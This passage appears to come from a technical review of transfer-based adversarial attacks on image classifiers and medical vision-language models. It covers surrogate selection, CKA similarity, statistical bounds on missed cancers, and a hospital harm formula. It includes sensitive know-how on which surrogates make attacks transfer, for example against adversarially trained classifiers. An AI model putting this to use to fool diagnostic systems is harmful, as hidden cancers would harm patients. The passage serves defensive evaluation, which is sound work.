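The attack could change each pixel value by up to 20 levels, about eight times the limit Bortsova and colleagues used. Random noise within the same limits had a negligible effect, but Wang, Yang and colleagues drew it uniformly from −20 to 20, which gives an RMSE of about 11.5 levels. The attack pushed many values to the limit, so it probably changed the images more. A shuffled version of the attack's pattern would have been a fairer control, though it seems very unlikely to cause a fall of 70 points.

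The choice of target matters for medical vision-language models too. Ghosh and colleagues found that their attack's success score was 0.67 on InternVL, 0.41 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model. (The uniform transfer among transformers that Curl and colleagues report would suggest otherwise, but old errors may explain it.)

Testing an adversarially trained model requires attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that such models block attacks made on ordinary surrogates but are surprisingly vulnerable to attacks made on other adversarially trained models. Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates also cut ordinary targets' accuracy to 26.6%, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. A hospital that tested its adversarially trained classifier only with ordinary surrogates would therefore overestimate the classifier's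 safety.

### Conclusions that depend on the models tested

Researchers who compare attacks face the same problem with targets. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet models. These included convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which vary how much of an image they process). Their transfer rate counts only examples that fooled the surrogate. The table shows some results for a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16 levels.

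| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 49.0% | 12.2% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| LinBP | 92.9% | 55.6% | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| SGM | 84.6% | 42.5% | 13.4% | 14.6% |

LinBP and SGM both alter how the gradient passes back through the surrogate. LinBP is the better attack on the two convolutional networks and SGM on the two transformers, so researchers could make either attack look better by their choice of targets. Yu and colleagues found several such reversals, and also found that the ranking of the attacks could change with the perturbation budget.

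Yu and colleagues propose three ways to combine the 18 targets: average their outputs into one model and attack that, count how many targets each example fools, or require each example to fool all 18. These measures can rank attacks differently. From an Inception v3 surrogate, the ILA attack fooled the most targets per image, about 5.5 including the surrogate, but came third from last against the averaged model. When an example had to fool all 18 targets, the highest success rate was 5.6%, and Yu and colleagues conclude from this that earlier work overestimated transfer.

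That conclusion holds for an attacker who needs one image to fool every model. But a hospital typically runs one classifier per task, and if that were the DenseNet-121 in the table, the relevant figure would be 93%. The low rates on transformers are partly due to the attacks available at the time, since newer ones such as OPS transfer to transformers far better.

### Choosing surrogates by similarity

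Nobody can test every surrogate, because an attacker can always train a new one. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that a full test would have to find every region of possible images where the target's weaknesses overlap with those of some surrogate, and that mapping these regions is infeasible. They also cite a proof that a related optimization problem is computationally hard, but the proof concerns attacks on training data and adds little here.

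They suggest testing surrogates both similar and dissimilar to the target, in the hope of covering different weaknesses. To measure similarity they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images:

1. Run the same $m$ images through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. For each network, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. Call the tables $K$ and $L$.
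3. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply matching entries of the centred tables, add up the products, and divide by a number that makes two identical tables score 1.

*MIPIC* (2026), a paper on representation learning, gives the standard formula, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix that does the centring and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

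Imagine four scans, one diseased and one healthy from each of two scanners. One network separates them only by disease and another only by scanner, so their CKA is 0. A third network separates them equally by disease and by scanner, and its CKA with the first is 0.71.

CKA compares two networks' responses to real images, but transfer depends on how those responses change when someone alters the pixels. Two networks could arrange the scans identically in their representations, giving a CKA of 1, even if one relies on fine texture and the other on shape. An attack that changes texture to fool the first network might not transfer to the second.

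Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or higher with the target, and at least one about 0.35 or lower. These thresholds come from an earlier study of 20 convolutional networks. Scores in that study ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each threshold is about two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only four or five of the 190 possible pairs would meet each threshold, and most of the 20 networks would have no surrogate similar enough to use. Cox and Bunzel advise adjusting the thresholds to the application, and transformers and medical models would certainly need that.

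They say regression-based estimators would turn the test results into a risk estimate, but they specify no estimator and report no experiment. Their evidence that CKA predicts transfer comes from the same earlier study, Klause and Bunzel (2025), *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*.

The evidence that similarity between networks predicts transfer is weak. Klause and Bunzel tried four kinds of correlation between similarity and transfer and found no attack for which the relation held across networks. They then trained a decision tree to predict the transfer rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For targeted versions of attacks that need no gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate. Across all targeted attacks, only 8% were that close, and the tree's squared error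 was slightly larger than that of always guessing the average. The tree was also worse than guessing the average for projected gradient descent and the single-step attack, which are the usual basis of transfer attacks.

CKA may contribute little even to the good predictions. Klause and Bunzel split the data at random, so the same networks could appear in both the training and test sets. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, so the tree could have learned how each network usually fares. A better test would hold out every pair involving a given network and compare trees with and without the CKA score.

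The transfer rates also look wrong. DeepFool stops at the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so it should transfer badly, but its reported transfer rate is 92%. Untargeted projected gradient descent, which should transfer much better, has the lowest rate, 46%. The most accurate networks appear to be the most vulnerable. These results would make sense if the figures were the share of images that the target still classified correctly. That is only an inference, but if it is right, the tree's best predictions were for attacks that hardly transferred.

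Other ways of choosing surrogates have more direct support. Hwang, Han and colleagues measure the similarity of 69 ImageNet classifiers by how well attacks transfer between them, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. A tester could compare candidate surrogates in the same way and keep those whose attacks behave differently. For a medical classifier, the pool should at least include the public network it was built on, if there is one, along with some models that match the classifier in pretraining, data and architecture and some that differ.

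### No severe errors in 100 images

A test may find no severe errors simply because it was small. If the true rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a surrogate's attack hides none of 100 cancers, it could still hide up to 3% of cancers in general. Only malignant images count towards the sample size $n$, so a test set of 1,000 images with 10% malignant gives the same bound.

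Images from the same patient are not independent. The pathology test set that Wang, Yang and colleagues used has 7,180 patches from 50 patients. With no severe errors, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.04% if all the patches were independent. If all the patches from one patient tended to succeed or fail together, there would effectively be only 50 observations, and the bound would be 5.8%. The correct bound lies between these, and resampling whole patients instead of patches would give a better estimate.

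More images don't help with surrogates that nobody tested. If an attacker's surrogate were a random draw from some population of models, the same formula would apply to surrogates:

| Surrogates tested, none dangerous | Share of all surrogates that could still be dangerous |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |

Testing with three surrogates, the minimum Cox and Bunzel recommend, or even with five, can therefore reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Real attackers also choose their surrogates, so even this calculation understates the defender's risk.

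Sampling error can also inflate the worst-case rate. Suppose 20 surrogates all have a true transfer rate of 5%, and a tester tries each on its own 100 images. There is a 73% chance that at least one will score 9% or more. The tester should measure the worst surrogate again on fresh images before reporting its rate.

### Attempt, transfer and harm

A dangerous surrogate harms nobody unless someone uses it. The expected harm from transferred attacks, per image the hospital processes, is

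$$P(\text{attempt}) \times \sum_s w_s \, P(\text{transfer} \mid s)\; H_s ,$$

where $H_s$ is the average harm when an attack from surrogate $s$ transfers. Different measurements bear on different parts of this formula:

| Measurement | Attempt | Transfer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a wrong answer, and who can alter images | Yes | No | No |
| What the attacker can learn or download | Partly | The weights $w_s$ | No |
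| Success rate or fall in AUC, by surrogate | No | Yes | No |
| Distortion | Partly, through the risk of getting caught | Yes, at a given size | Partly, if someone reviews the image |
| Missed disease and false alarms, counted separately | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cost matrix | No | No | Yes |

Expected cost combines transfer and harm, assuming that an attack is attempted. To judge how likely an attempt is, Bortsova and colleagues suggest asking whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input without detection. The answers can help identify systems that need protection, but they don't give a probability.

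The share of images that attackers alter is unknown, and it can matter more than anything a laboratory measures. If attackers alter one image in 10,000, the weighted transfer rate is 20%, and a quarter of the successful attacks hide a cancer, then five cancers are hidden per million images. But if the share of altered images could be anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the estimate ranges from 50 to 0.05, and measuring the transfer rate more precisely hardly narrows that range. The hospital can still use the transfer and harm figures to estimate what would happen if someone attacked.

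The parts of the formula also affect each other, because an attack that transfers easily is more tempting. If a hospital announces which public foundation model its classifier uses, attackers are more likely to use a matching surrogate, and the announcement may also encourage people who would otherwise not have tried.
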